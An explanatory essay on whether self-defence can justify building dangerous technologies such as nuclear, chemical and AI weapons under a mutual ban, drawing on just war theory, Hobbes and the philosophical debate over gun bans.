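# Self-defence as a justification for developing dangerous technology under a mutual ban

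## What is the self-defence argument for building a dangerous technology?

According to the self-defence argument, a state or company may develop a technology capable of enormous harm because it needs that technology to avert wrongful harm from others. In everyday terms, the argument is "if we don't build it, they will." Governments have defended nuclear weapons this way since the 1940s, and politicians now talk similarly about artificial intelligence. The argument is persuasive because almost everybody accepts that a person under attack may do things to the attacker that would otherwise be wrong.

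The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940) made an early version of this argument to the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They explained how to make an atomic bomb and why Britain should start at once. They had no information that Germany was working on one, but they thought it "quite conceivable" because the underlying physics was in print, and a plant for separating the uranium need not be large enough to attract attention. They wrote that no shelter would protect people on a large scale and that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb." Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late.

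Ten years later President Harry Truman gave the same kind of reason for building the hydrogen bomb, which advisers expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the day. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) begins with the president's responsibility to see that the country can defend itself against "any possible aggressor". In September 2026 President Donald Trump opposed calls to slow AI development on the grounds that the United States must not lose its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said (Sweta Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had just called for a slowdown, but their proposals depended on rivals cooperating, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

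### When a person may use force

If a man comes into his neighbour's kitchen with a knife, meaning to kill her out of envy, only strict pacifists would deny that she may fight back. Explaining why she may, and how far she may go, is surprisingly difficult, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), but philosophers mostly work with four conditions.

The threat must be wrongful. The man's threat is wrongful because she has done nothing to give him a right to kill her. If she had attacked him first and he had picked up the knife to hold her off, she could not plead self-defence against him.

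The man must also be liable, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost his right not to be harmed in her defence. That is why he may not fight back when she resists, or claim compensation afterwards. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to lose this right. Suppose he attacked her because he mistakenly believed, on good evidence, that she was about to murder him. Some hold that he keeps his right, because he is not to blame. Others hold that he loses it, because he risked someone's life and it is fairer for him to bear the harm than for her to. The same difficulty arises when states arm because they have misread each other.

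The defender's response must be necessary, which means that nothing less harmful would avert the threat. If she can stop her attacker by breaking his arm, she may not kill him. Harm to him counts for less than harm to her, so she need not break her own arm to spare him a broken leg. Only the means she has are relevant, so if she never learned karate, it makes no difference that a karate blow would harmlessly knock him out. The chance of success also matters. If killing him has a 90 per cent chance of saving her life and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance, killing him probably still meets the necessity condition. If breaking his arm has a 70 per cent chance, perhaps it doesn't.

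The fourth condition is proportionality. Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, gives the rough rule that the bad effects of a defensive act must not be excessive in relation to the good ones. If the man only means to slap her, and she could stop him only by killing him, she has to accept the slap. The rule is far stricter about harm to bystanders. She may harm a would-be killer more than he threatens to harm her, but if her only weapon would also injure a child in the next room, the good she achieves must considerably exceed the injury to the child. McMahan calls the limit on harm to the attacker narrow proportionality and the limit on harm to bystanders wide proportionality.

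For technology, the wide kind matters most. A weapons programme can endanger its own staff, people who live near the laboratory and, if the weapon is dangerous enough, populations on other continents. Hardly any of these people have threatened anyone.

### The argument, step by step

Put together, these conditions give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival may acquire an offensive capability.
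2. With that capability, the rival would threaten grave and wrongful harm.
3. Developing the technology is necessary to avert that harm.
4. The risks of developing it are proportionate to the harm it would avert.
5. So developing it is permissible.

Liability is part of premises 2 and 4 rather than a separate premise. The word "wrongful" brings it into premise 2, and premise 4 involves it because the size of an acceptable risk depends on who has to bear it.

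People who use the argument rarely state every step. Frisch and Peierls stated the first three premises and then made their recommendation; their worry about civilian deaths was about using the bomb, not making it. "Whoever wins AI wins" includes even fewer of the steps. It is a remark about losing a race, and it becomes a claim of self-defence only if the winner would go on to wrong the loser and nothing short of winning would prevent that.

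The argument is meant to show only that building the technology is permissible. A victim may usually choose not to fight back, but a government is defending other people and may think itself obliged to act, which is how Truman presented the matter.

Scientists challenged premises 3 and 4 during the hydrogen bomb debate itself. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon. Six members signed a majority annex that based its recommendation on proportionality, saying the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They argued that the bomb's power had no inherent limit and that radioactivity from even a few large ones might have global effects. They also disputed necessity. If the Soviet Union ever used such a bomb,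 they wrote, reprisals with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective", and an American programme would not deter the Russians from making theirs.

The six also doubted that the Russians would have the weapon within a decade. That proved wrong, as the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, but their point about reprisals did not depend on it. A country that can already retaliate against an attack needs some further reason to build a bigger bomb, however soon its rival might have one.

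### Masks, stockpiles and samples

"Developing the technology" in premise 3 can mean very different kinds of work. Any of it counts as defensive development if its purpose is to protect, and the history of chemical weapons has examples of each kind.

A protective measure, such as a gas mask, reduces the harm from an attack but can't be used to carry one out. By September 1939 nearly everybody in Britain had a gas mask, 38 million in all, according to the National Archives' *War Gas* (1941).

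A matching capability is the same weapon a rival might have, held by a state to deter an attack or respond to one. In his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (June 1942), President Franklin Roosevelt responded to reports that Japanese forces were using gas in China by promising "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if they continued. A government needs its own gas weapons to carry out that threat.

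Threat research means making or studying parts of a banned weapon to learn what defences to build. Britain closed its chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1950s, but the government laboratory at Porton Down still produces very small quantities of both kinds of agent. *The Truth About Porton Down*, a page from Dstl, the agency that runs the site, states that the purpose is to develop medical countermeasures and test systems. According to a written answer to Parliament in Hansard (1993), staff synthesised most of the chemical agents as needed, took some from the remains of old stocks, and usually grew the biological agents from cultures kept on site.

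A ban on possessing chemical weapons clearly rules out a stockpile but can still allow gas masks. Samples of nerve agent made to test mask filters are harder to classify, because they are the same substance as the weapon and outsiders have to take the chemist's purpose partly on trust. Even masks can alarm a neighbouring state, which may wonder why their owner expects a gas war. This is an example of what scholars call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond.

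Under the necessity condition, success in one kind of work can also weaken the case for another. If masks and shelters are good enough, a state has much less need for a stockpile. The sentence about shelters in the 1940 memorandum is so important because Frisch and Peierls had to dismiss protection before they could recommend a matching bomb.

### What counts as a mutual ban

A mutual ban is an agreement in which each party gives up an offensive capability on condition that the others do too. The scientists of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about whether giving up the hydrogen bomb should depend on that condition. Most of them wanted the United States to make an unqualified commitment not to develop it, and hoped to set an example. This would have left the Soviet Union free to build one. In a minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed something close to a mutual ban,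 in which the president would invite other nations to join in "a solemn pledge" against weapons of this category.

An agreement that bans only use is also not enough. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development, production or stockpiling, which later treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covered. Many governments joined while reserving a right to retaliate in kind, which made the protocol a no-first-use agreement, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Every party could keep a matching capability without breaking the protocol.

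A ban may also bind only some states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against building AI far more capable than humans. Each party would agree not to develop such a system and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The ban would be mutual among the parties but one-sided towards any state that stayed out, so the old argument for building would apply again, with that state as the rival. To address this problem, the draft would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to a superintelligence if unsupervised, because its drafters believe that not even one may be created anywhere.

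Supporters of a ban also appeal to self-defence, but they use it to justify stopping others from building the technology. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that argues for a ban by treaty, describes a scenario in which the major powers warn that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and would react in "their own self-defense".

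### Where a ban meets the argument

A mutual ban can make premise 1 false, because if every rival keeps the agreement, none of them acquires the capability and there is no threat to avert. How likely rivals are to comply depends on what they want. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the contest over superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to a race and will race only if they believe that others will. A ban that such states trust removes their motive for building. Critics of a moratorium think that each state gains by defecting, even if all might be better off if nobody built, so signing a ban does not by itself reassure anyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) answers these critics with a formal model in which a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, and is more likely to do so the worse the state believes losing control of the technology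 would be.

A ban may also undercut premise 3 even if some threat remains. Suppose a rival is still tempted to build the weapon, but an agreement with verification, which lets the parties check on one another, would probably hold it back. The agreement is then a less harmful defence than the weapon, as breaking an attacker's arm is less harmful than killing him. The strength of this objection depends on whether the agreement is really available and how likely it is to work. Truman conceded part of this in 1950, when he said the work would go on "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". Fermi and Rabi wanted to offer an agreement first. They thought a pledge was worth having even without control machinery, because available instruments would very probably detect another country's preparations once they led to a test.

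The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who destroys his own Taser and then says he had only his gun left to defend himself with. Most people find this justification weak. A government that cites the absence of a ban to justify building a dangerous technology is open to a similar objection if it never seriously sought one.

The five steps also leave out the promise that a state makes when it signs a ban. A state that builds after signing breaks its word to others who gave up the same weapon because they relied on that promise. One could therefore accept all four premises and still deny that the state may build. One could also reply that the promise was conditional, so a rival's cheating cancels it and the state may build after all.

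This leaves open whether a mutual ban removes the self-defence justification entirely or only in part, and which defensive development the ban's exemption should allow.

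## Can self-defence justify preparing weapons as well as using them?

Self-defence can justify preparing for an attack as well as resisting one, but preparation is harder to justify. Suppose the woman in the kitchen had bought a gun a year before her neighbour came in with his knife. When she bought it, nobody was attacking her, and perhaps nobody ever would. The gun might go off by accident, a burglar might steal it, or the neighbour might hear about it and buy one too. Many of the people at risk, such as her children and the burglar's next victim, have done nothing to threaten her.

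A state developing a weapon in peacetime is in the same position as she was that year. Philosophers worked out the conditions of liability, necessity and proportionality mainly for the moment of attack, and each applies differently when an attack is only a possibility.

### Before there is an attacker

Theories of liability usually start from something the attacker is doing. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that a victim may kill an attacker because he will otherwise violate her right not to be killed, whether or not he is to blame. Jeff McMahan thinks liability depends on responsibility for the threat, and he applies this to people who have not yet attacked. According to van der Linden's *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016), McMahan compares terrorists who are planning an attack to sleeping soldiers in a war of aggression. Neither group is dangerous at that moment,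 but both intend to help kill people who have done nothing to warrant it, so in his view others may kill them to prevent it.

A plan may therefore be enough to make someone liable. A rival that could build a weapon but has not decided to do so has done much less. This is the main difficulty in justifying preventive war, which means attacking a state because it may become dangerous later. Pre-emptive war, against an enemy about to strike, is easier to justify because the enemy has already chosen to attack. Supporters of preventive war reply that good intelligence can sometimes make a distant threat nearly as certain as an immediate one.

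Preparation avoids much of this difficulty. Building a weapon does not kill anyone in the rival country, so the builder need not show that anyone there is liable to be killed. But if nobody there is liable yet, they all keep their full protection against the programme's risks. A leak that killed people in the rival's cities would count as harm to bystanders, as it would anywhere else.

Necessity is harder to establish a year before an attack, because the defender has more time to find a less harmful option. A woman with a man coming at her has a few seconds and whatever is within reach. A year earlier, she could have changed the locks or gone to the police. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) treats necessity as a comparison of risks, in which a defender may choose the more harmful option only if the extra protection is worth the extra harm it risks. A state with ten years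 to prepare has many more options to weigh than one already under attack.

Some defences, like the atomic bomb that Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to develop, take too long to build for a state to wait until the threat is clear. That is a reason to start the work, but not necessarily to finish it. A state can begin with the slowest steps and stop if the threat fades, so it has to ask at each stage whether the work is still necessary.

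Proportionality also changes, because the state has to allow for the chance that it will never need the weapon. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of using a new weapon over the next twenty years, in an attack that would kill a million people. If holding the same weapon would halve that chance, building it would save 50,000 lives on average. But if the programme also had a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would kill two million people, many of them abroad, it would cause 20,000 accidental deaths on average.

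A simple count of lives favours building the weapon. But the accident's victims would be bystanders, so the stricter limit applies, and it is debatable whether saving two and a half times as many people as the accident kills is enough. If the rival's chance of attacking were 2 per cent instead of 10, the weapon would save only 10,000 lives on average and the programme would be clearly wrong. The answer depends heavily on the chance that the rival will attack, which is probably the figure the government knows least about.

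### Risks to people who have threatened nobody

Accidents are the simplest case, since the builder causes the harm directly. With theft and imitation, somebody else makes the final choice. A thief is responsible for what he does with a stolen weapon, but the government that built it made the theft possible and could foresee it, much as the woman could foresee a burglar finding her gun. She should take that risk into account even if most of the blame would fall on the burglar.

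Van der Linden's work on armed drones provides evidence about states imitating one another. The United States used drones to kill suspected militants in Pakistan from 2004. By the time he was writing, Britain had used armed drones in Afghanistan, and Israel had used them in Gaza and Sinai. China and Iran had long-range models, and India, Russia and Turkey were among the countries developing them. Van der Linden argues that American policy was already speeding up the spread of drones and that new legal rules permitting targeted killing would speed it up further.

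The list of countries does not show how much of the spread was imitation, because armed drones are useful and some of these states would probably have built them anyway. The same uncertainty affects the claim that "if we don't build it, they will." The first builder adds little to the danger from imitation if its rivals would build the weapon regardless, but it helps create the threat it wanted protection from if they build the weapon because it did.

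### Just preparation for war

Traditional just war theory has two main parts, *jus ad bellum*, about when a state may go to war, and *jus in bello*, about how it may fight. In recent decades philosophers and theologians have added *jus ante bellum*, about just preparation for war, though people disagreed about such preparation long before that. George Washington told Congress in 1790 that being prepared for war was one of the most effective ways of preserving peace, while Immanuel Kant thought that standing armies were a constant menace because they provoked other nations to arm. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) includes both views in a survey that covers making and stockpiling arms, placing forces, intelligence and training.

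The field of jus ante bellum is still unsettled. In *Jus Ante Bellum*, Wertheimer recounts that Steven Haines, a British international lawyer, had never come across the term when he agreed to speak on the subject at a New York conference in 2010. Haines searched for it and found a single citation, to an anthology of Wertheimer's own. Fifteen years later, Lubin still found no established meaning and thought that international law had largely avoided the subject.

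Ned Dobos's book *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020) challenges the common, often unnoticed assumption that if some wars are just, a state may keep an army to fight them. An army has drawbacks even when there is no just war for it to fight, and these could be too great to justify keeping one. The *Introduction* (2021) to a journal symposium on the book describes his topic as the justification of "war building" rather than "war making".

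Dobos describes five kinds of harm besides the financial cost. Three of them are that military training wears down soldiers' natural aversion to killing, that armies sometimes seize power, and that military values can spread into civilian life. The other two are the most relevant to weapons programmes.

An army can provoke the attack it is meant to deter. Forces that a government calls defensive can usually invade as well, and a neighbour who can't tell what the government intends may strike first. In the numerical example above, the weapon halved the rival's chance of attacking. If building it instead frightened the rival and raised that chance from 10 to 12 per cent, the weapon would cause 20,000 more deaths on average, not counting accidents.

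The other is that governments may use their armies in unjust wars. Dobos argues that even well-meaning leaders overestimate their chances of winning and their ability to keep casualties down, and that they blame enemy civilians too much for the conflict. He concludes that people should assume any war they are tempted to fight is unjust in some way. But Dobos isn't a pacifist, and he leaves open whether every country should give up its army. Swanson (2022), who reviewed the book for the anti-war group World BEYOND War, says Dobos thinks this should be decided case by case.

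### The duty to be ready

Cécile Fabre calls this the best case yet against standing armies, but rejects its conclusion. In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, she starts from the idea that just wars usually protect other people. Soldiers defend the basic rights of their fellow citizens, and sometimes of foreigners facing massacre. If people have a duty to give this protection when it is needed, they may also have a duty to make sure beforehand that they can.

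Fabre explains this with the example of a child drowning in a pond. A man on the bank who can't swim has no duty to jump in, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But if he could have foreseen that he would probably face this situation, and could easily have learned to swim, he did wrong by not learning. Fabre calls the duty to learn a prospective duty, a term she takes from the philosopher Chiara Cordelli. In the same way, a state that can foresee a reasonably high chance of grave attacks on people it ought to protect should prepare to protect them.

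Nobody has a duty to prepare if doing so would burden them excessively, and nobody may prepare in a way that places burdens on third parties which those people could not reasonably be expected to bear. Fabre counts the risk of physical harm as one of these burdens. The man should learn to swim, for example, but he may not endanger other bathers while practising.

Fabre replies to Dobos's objections that for many countries, including stable Western democracies, having an army is unlikely to provoke an attack. That seems fair for ordinary armies, but a country that is unlikely to be attacked also has less need for an army to defend itself, unless the army is the reason nobody attacks. Fabre can still appeal to the duty to protect foreigners.

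Her answer about unjust wars is more cautious. She accepts Dobos's view that any war people feel tempted to fight is probably unjust in some way. She also accepts that wrongfully exposing someone to harm is worse than wrongfully failing to save someone else from it. So if the two risks were equal and fell on different people, the state should abolish its army. But she points out that an army may protect many more people than it endangers. Some people may be both endangered and protected, and they might reasonably consent to the risk in return for the protection.

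These replies work less well for the most dangerous technologies. A germ that spreads between people could kill far more people than the programme was meant to protect. Most of the victims would live in countries the programme didn't protect, so hardly any of them could be presumed to consent. Fabre's argument also supports having some means of protecting citizens, but a duty to protect them doesn't require any particular kind of weapon.

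### Choosing how to prepare

Harry van der Linden thinks that states should prepare for war in ways that minimise the risk of starting or fighting one unjustly. His *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010) sets out six principles and concludes that the United States fails all of them. One principle is that a country's basic defence structure should suit the only just purpose of military force, which he takes to be protecting people against massive violations of human rights by large-scale armed violence. Another is that it should balance security against other goods such as health and education.

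Drones can affect the decision to fight. NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011 needed no ground troops, and van der Linden thinks this is partly why President Barack Obama announced it instead of seeking approval from Congress. When a war puts few of a country's own soldiers at risk, voters have less reason to ask whether it is worth fighting. A government that builds a weapon purely for defence could still leave its successors more inclined to use force.

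Wertheimer objects that van der Linden's principles are unsuitable as rules of just war. He argues that such rules should be ones that states could reasonably hope to adopt and enforce together, because each gains when the others comply. It is hard to imagine a world court deciding whether a country spends too much on its army and too little on schools. Wertheimer agrees with van der Linden that Americans give security far too much weight, but thinks each country has to settle such questions through its own politics.

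Wertheimer's objection concerns which moral claims could become international rules, so van der Linden's principles might still be good guides for a single government. A ban on a particular weapon is also much closer to what Wertheimer wants than a general duty to prepare justly, because each state benefits when the others do without the weapon, and "do not build this" is a clearer instruction than "balance your priorities". In *Drone Warfare and Just War Theory* (2018), van der Linden uses his principles to argue for an international ban on armed drones.

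### Two duties for AI weapons

In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic apply these ideas to weapons that use AI in choosing and attacking targets, for example to recognise objects or advise a commander. They agree with Fabre that a state may keep an army, and they think it may invest in AI weapons to protect its people. But they think it still has to justify the particular way it prepares, and they propose two duties.

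The first is to test a weapon rigorously before deploying it and check that it can comply with international law. AI systems often fail outside the conditions they were built for, and operators may not notice or understand why. Regan and Davidovic want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, with new tests when an army moves it to a new environment. They also want armies to introduce such systems gradually and compare them with alternatives, including a human doing the same job.

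A state can do all of this by itself. However, the duty applies before deployment, and some technologies are dangerous earlier. An untested targeting system does little harm while it stays in a laboratory, but a pathogen can escape the laboratory long before anyone decides to use it. A similar duty for pathogens would therefore have to begin before the first experiment.

The second duty is to develop AI weapons in ways that do not frighten other states into deploying theirs too soon. It supports the first, because a government that thinks it is about to lose a decisive advantage may skip its tests. AI makes such fear likely. A foreign observer can't tell from the outside whether a weapon uses AI, and any assessment of a rival's software soon goes out of date. States may also believe that, because these systems are so fast, whoever strikes first will win.

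A state acting alone can do something about this. It can stop boasting of overwhelming superiority and avoid talk of an "AI arms race". It can also publish the principles it follows and describe its testing process without revealing how particular weapons work. Regan and Davidovic give the example of the US Department of Defense, which adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. They think such a public commitment can reassure other states that they can test properly without falling behind.

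Much of the rest of their list depends on other governments agreeing: shared definitions, codes of conduct, limits on where autonomous systems may operate, and inspections. One state could share safety techniques on its own, but doing so may help an enemy build more effective weapons. Regan and Davidovic leave each state to weigh that danger against the danger of the enemy deploying unreliable ones.

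Regan and Davidovic state the second duty in two ways. In some places they require a state to minimise the likelihood of a security dilemma, and in others to develop its weapons in ways that do not trigger one. A state can meet the weaker requirement by itself, by doing its best to reassure others, but it can't guarantee the stronger one, because the result depends on what other governments believe. The weaker reading is fairer to a state with suspicious neighbours. But if the neighbours are alarmed anyway, the extra danger still counts against the programme under proportionality, however careful the state has been.

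### What each kind of defensive development can claim without a ban

Protective measures are the easiest to justify. A state can justify making gas masks or vaccines without identifying a liable attacker, because these are not weapons, and a vaccine works equally well against a deliberate attack and an accidental leak. Even a small chance of an attack can justify the expense.

Self-defence is a much weaker justification for developing a weapon to match a rival's. The state needs good evidence that the rival is likely to acquire the weapon and use it wrongfully, and reason to think that protective measures, existing forces and negotiation would not be enough. The weapon must make an attack less likely overall, even after accounting for the chance that it provokes the rival or leads other states to copy it. The benefit must also considerably exceed the risk to bystanders. A programme that meets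 these conditions when it begins may no longer meet them five years later, and one that could cause an accident that kills people all over the world will rarely meet them at all.

The case for threat research depends on the protective measure it serves. If chemists need a few grams of nerve agent to test a filter, the reasons for making the filter also justify making those few grams, but not a barrel. Inventing a new agent to see whether a defence is possible is harder to justify, because thieves and imitators could use the discovery at once, while the defence might take years to develop or turn out to be impossible.

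## If everyone obeyed a ban, would any self-defence justification remain?

Governments that object to a ban usually say that their rivals might cheat. We can test whether they have any other objection by imagining a ban under which every party has permanently given up the weapon and knows that the others have too. No real ban works this well, and a reasonable suspicion of cheating changes the case a good deal. But if a state could justify building the weapon even under such a ban, no amount of verification would remove its justification.

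If every party complies with the ban, premise 1 of the self-defence argument is false for all of them, so none can justify building the technology by saying "if we don't build it, they will." They could still face other threats. A state may want the weapon to hold off an enemy with a bigger army, and some dangers come from people who didn't sign the ban or from natural causes.

### Giving up a sword

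In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines people living without any government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining forces with others. In chapter 14, Hobbes gives each of them a right to do whatever they judge will keep them alive. Anything might help against an enemy, so each has a right to everything, including other people's bodies, and as a result nobody is safe.

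Hobbes's solution is a rule that each man should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up this right to all things and be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he need not give it up, because he would only make himself their prey. But later in the same chapter, Hobbes writes that a promise not to defend oneself from force by force is always void.

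A person can give up a means of defence and still keep the right to defend himself. People give up rights to get something in return, which here is their survival. If a man promised to stand still while somebody killed him, he would defeat that purpose, so Hobbes thinks he can't have meant it. A man who gives up his sword because everyone else is giving up theirs has made no such promise. He has one weapon fewer but much less to fear, and if somebody attacks him anyway, he may still use his fists or bar the door.

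In *Hobbes on Resistance*, a review of a book by Susanne Sreedhar, Martinich reports two principles that Sreedhar finds in Hobbes. People transfer only the rights they have to give up for an agreement to achieve its purpose, and they can't transfer a right if doing so would defeat that purpose. On these principles, a state that accepts a ban on bombs keeps its right to have air-raid shelters, unless the shelters would stop the ban from working.

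However, Hobbes also relies on the principle that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means. If that held without limit, a state that kept its right of self-defence would keep a right to every weapon that might serve it, and no ban could bind anyone. Martinich thinks the principle is too strong. He suggests that people who accept a government keep only the right to resist an immediate attack, and give up the rights they would need for longer-term resistance. A right this narrow would not cover developing a weapon, which takes years.

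Hobbes's subjects can perhaps safely accept such a narrow right because a ruler protects them. States have no ruler, so they have reason to keep a broader one that includes preparing for an attack by means the ban allows.

### The gun and the accomplice

The most detailed philosophical debate about giving up a means of defence concerns private guns. The American philosopher Lester Hunt, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, argues that because a gun comes closest to being an effective means of self-defence, the right of self-defence includes a right to acquire and use one. This is Hobbes's principle about means applied to a particular weapon.

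Michael Huemer's *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (2019) supports the same conclusion with a case called Gun Grab. A killer breaks into a house. His victim has a gun and would defend herself successfully, but an accomplice grabs it and runs away, and the killer murders her. The accomplice's act is nearly as bad as murder. Huemer thinks that a government banning guns does the same to every citizen who would otherwise have saved herself with one. In his view, a government may ban guns only if the ban prevents many times more harm than it causes.

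Jeff McMahan rejects the comparison with the accomplice. In a 2012 *New York Times* essay, he argued that a gun is only one means of self-defence, and self-defence only one means to security against attack, which is the basic right. A ban takes away a person's gun, but it also means she will need one less often. If she is safer on balance, the ban respects the right from which her right of self-defence derives. The accomplice does not make the victim safer, because he leaves the killer as dangerous as before. In *A Challenge to Gun Rights* (2015), McMahan says the proper comparison is with a third party who disarms both killer and victim and then protects the victim.

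McMahan's *Why Gun ‘Control’ Is Not Enough* (2012), extracted on Turtle Talk, describes what he expects to happen without a ban. When most citizens carry guns, criminals get better guns and become readier to use them. People who arm themselves may be safer than they would be unarmed, but everyone without a gun becomes increasingly vulnerable. Each person then has a good reason to buy a gun, but together their purchases leave many of them in more danger.

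McMahan tests his view on prisons, where the state already denies people every weapon. Prisoners live among unusually violent men, many of them in rival gangs, and guards often arrive too late. If widespread gun ownership made people safer by deterring attacks, prisoners would be safer with guns instead of guards, which hardly anyone would believe. McMahan concludes that the state doesn't violate a prisoner's rights by keeping guns from him, provided that each prisoner can expect to be safer than if all of them could have guns. He notes that the murder rate in American local jails between 2000 and 2010 was 3 per 100,000, compared with 4.7 in the country as a whole in 2011.

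Buchanan and Stell, in *McMahan’s Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*, reply that prison is a special case. Prisoners depend completely on the authorities, who therefore owe them protection, whereas under American law the police have no duty to protect any particular citizen. A prison can also enforce a ban far better than a country can. They predict that a gun ban outside prison would create a black market and corrupt the police, as Prohibition did. They think McMahan has shown, at most, that people would be safer if both the ban and police protection were fully effective.

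Much of this objection has no force here, since a ban that everyone obeys is fully effective. Only the point about protection remains. In *Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, Huemer (2016) describes the case of Ruth Bunnell, who called the San Jose police in 1972 to say that her estranged husband was coming to murder her. They told her to call back when he got there. He arrived 45 minutes later and immediately stabbed her to death. The courts dismissed a claim against the city, which had argued that it never had a duty to protect her.

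### When the attacker doesn't need a gun

Bunnell's husband used a knife, so a gun ban that everybody obeyed would not have saved her. Huemer makes this the centre of his case against McMahan. He imagines a woman whose unstable ex-husband has beaten her before and outweighs her by 70 pounds. She wants a gun because he is stronger than she is, whether or not he has one too. If both of them obey a ban, she is at his mercy. A man who must walk home at night through gang territory is in the same position, because he can't fight off a gang with a knife or pepper spray.

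These people would be less safe if everyone obeyed the ban. McMahan's argument seems to require that a ban make each person safer, and Huemer points out that this is false. A ban might make most people safer, but then it would sacrifice the woman for the others, and Huemer thinks that rights exist to prevent that.

One possible answer is that the government doesn't know who these people are. As far as it can tell, every citizen is more likely to gain from the ban than to lose by it. Huemer calls this the Ignorance Defense and replies with a story about a sheriff. A crime has enraged a village, and unless somebody goes to jail there will be riots in which several innocent people may die. Almost everyone agrees that the sheriff must not frame an innocent man. In Huemer's variant, Opaque Framing, the sheriff invents evidence against whoever owns a car with a certain licence plate, without knowing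 who that is. Each villager is now less likely to suffer unjustly than if the riots went ahead. But Huemer argues that it would be very odd if not knowing the man's identity made it permissible to frame him.

In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), Crummett and Swenson accept that a ban leaves some people less safe. They still think McMahan's conclusion is nearly right, because they judge a ban by each person's expected security, given what the government knows. Their main example comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare.

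Six people are locked in six suitcases, one in each. Five of the suitcases are on a railway track in front of a runaway trolley, and the sixth is on a footbridge above. Pushing the sixth onto the track would stop the trolley, killing the person inside and saving the other five. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so each person has a one in six chance of dying if you push and a five in six chance if you don't. Someone who cared about all six and had no other information would push.

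Hare supports this by splitting the choice into parts. Imagine six tracks, each with one person and a suitcase on a footbridge. Five of the people are on the tracks and one is inside a suitcase, but you can't tell which. At each track, pushing the suitcase off the footbridge has a five in six chance of saving the person there and a one in six chance of killing him. A surgeon may operate at much worse odds. So you ought to push at each track, although pushing at all six will certainly kill one person who would otherwise have lived. Crummett and Swenson conclude that an action doesn't violate anyone's right to security if, as far as the person acting can tell, it gives everyone the best chance of staying safe.

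On this view, ignorance does not excuse everything. In another of Huemer's cases, someone ties up a family of five where wolves roam, without knowing which of them the wolves will eat. Crummett and Swenson agree that this is plainly murderous, because it puts the whole family in more danger.

Opaque Framing is harder for them because the sheriff does lower each villager's risk. They don't discuss that case, but they consider a government that kills a hundred people in medical experiments to prevent 101 deaths from disease. They suggest that people may have stronger reasons to avoid being knowingly killed by their own government than to avoid an equally early death from illness. A villager could likewise prefer a slightly greater risk from riots to living under a sheriff who jails innocent people on purpose. This is a reasonable answer, but accepting it means conceding that people can claim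 more than security from their government.

### Fair and unfair ways of being safer

A woman is safer when other people lose their guns, but losing her own doesn't make her safer, so she would be safest if everyone except her had to give theirs up. Crummett and Swenson use an example to show that this isn't a good objection to a ban. Abby and Bob are both under attack. A shotgun is on its way to Abby and a rifle to Bob, but each needs the other weapon. Each has a 25 per cent chance of survival if nobody interferes and a 75 per cent chance if somebody switches the guns. Sending both guns to one of them would give that person a 90 per cent chance and the other only 5 per cent.

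Clearly one should switch the guns. Abby can't complain that she would have been even safer with both guns, because giving her both would be unfair to Bob. So the comparison must exclude actions that are wrong for some other reason.

The same reasoning applies to a ban between states. Suppose two equally strong rivals could each build a new weapon. If both build it, each has a 10 per cent chance of suffering a devastating attack over the next twenty years. If neither does, the chance is 4 per cent. If only one builds it, that state's risk falls to 2 per cent and the other's rises to 15. Each state would be safest as the only one with the weapon, but neither can expect the other to accept this. Allowing both to build it and banning both from building it each treat the states equally, but the ban leaves both much safer. A state that complies gives up some safety, but it could have had that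 extra safety only by putting its rival at greater risk.

For people like the woman with the violent ex-husband, Crummett and Swenson borrow a proposal from the philosopher David DeGrazia. He would let people own handguns only if they pass a demanding safety course and show a special need, such as living in a dangerous neighbourhood or far from a police station. If the government could reliably identify people with such a need, it could exempt them and still ban guns for everyone else. Applicants' own word would not be enough, since many would exaggerate or lie about the danger. Even if some people in real danger can't prove it, the ban may still be right, because as far as the government can tell, each applicant without proof is safer under it.

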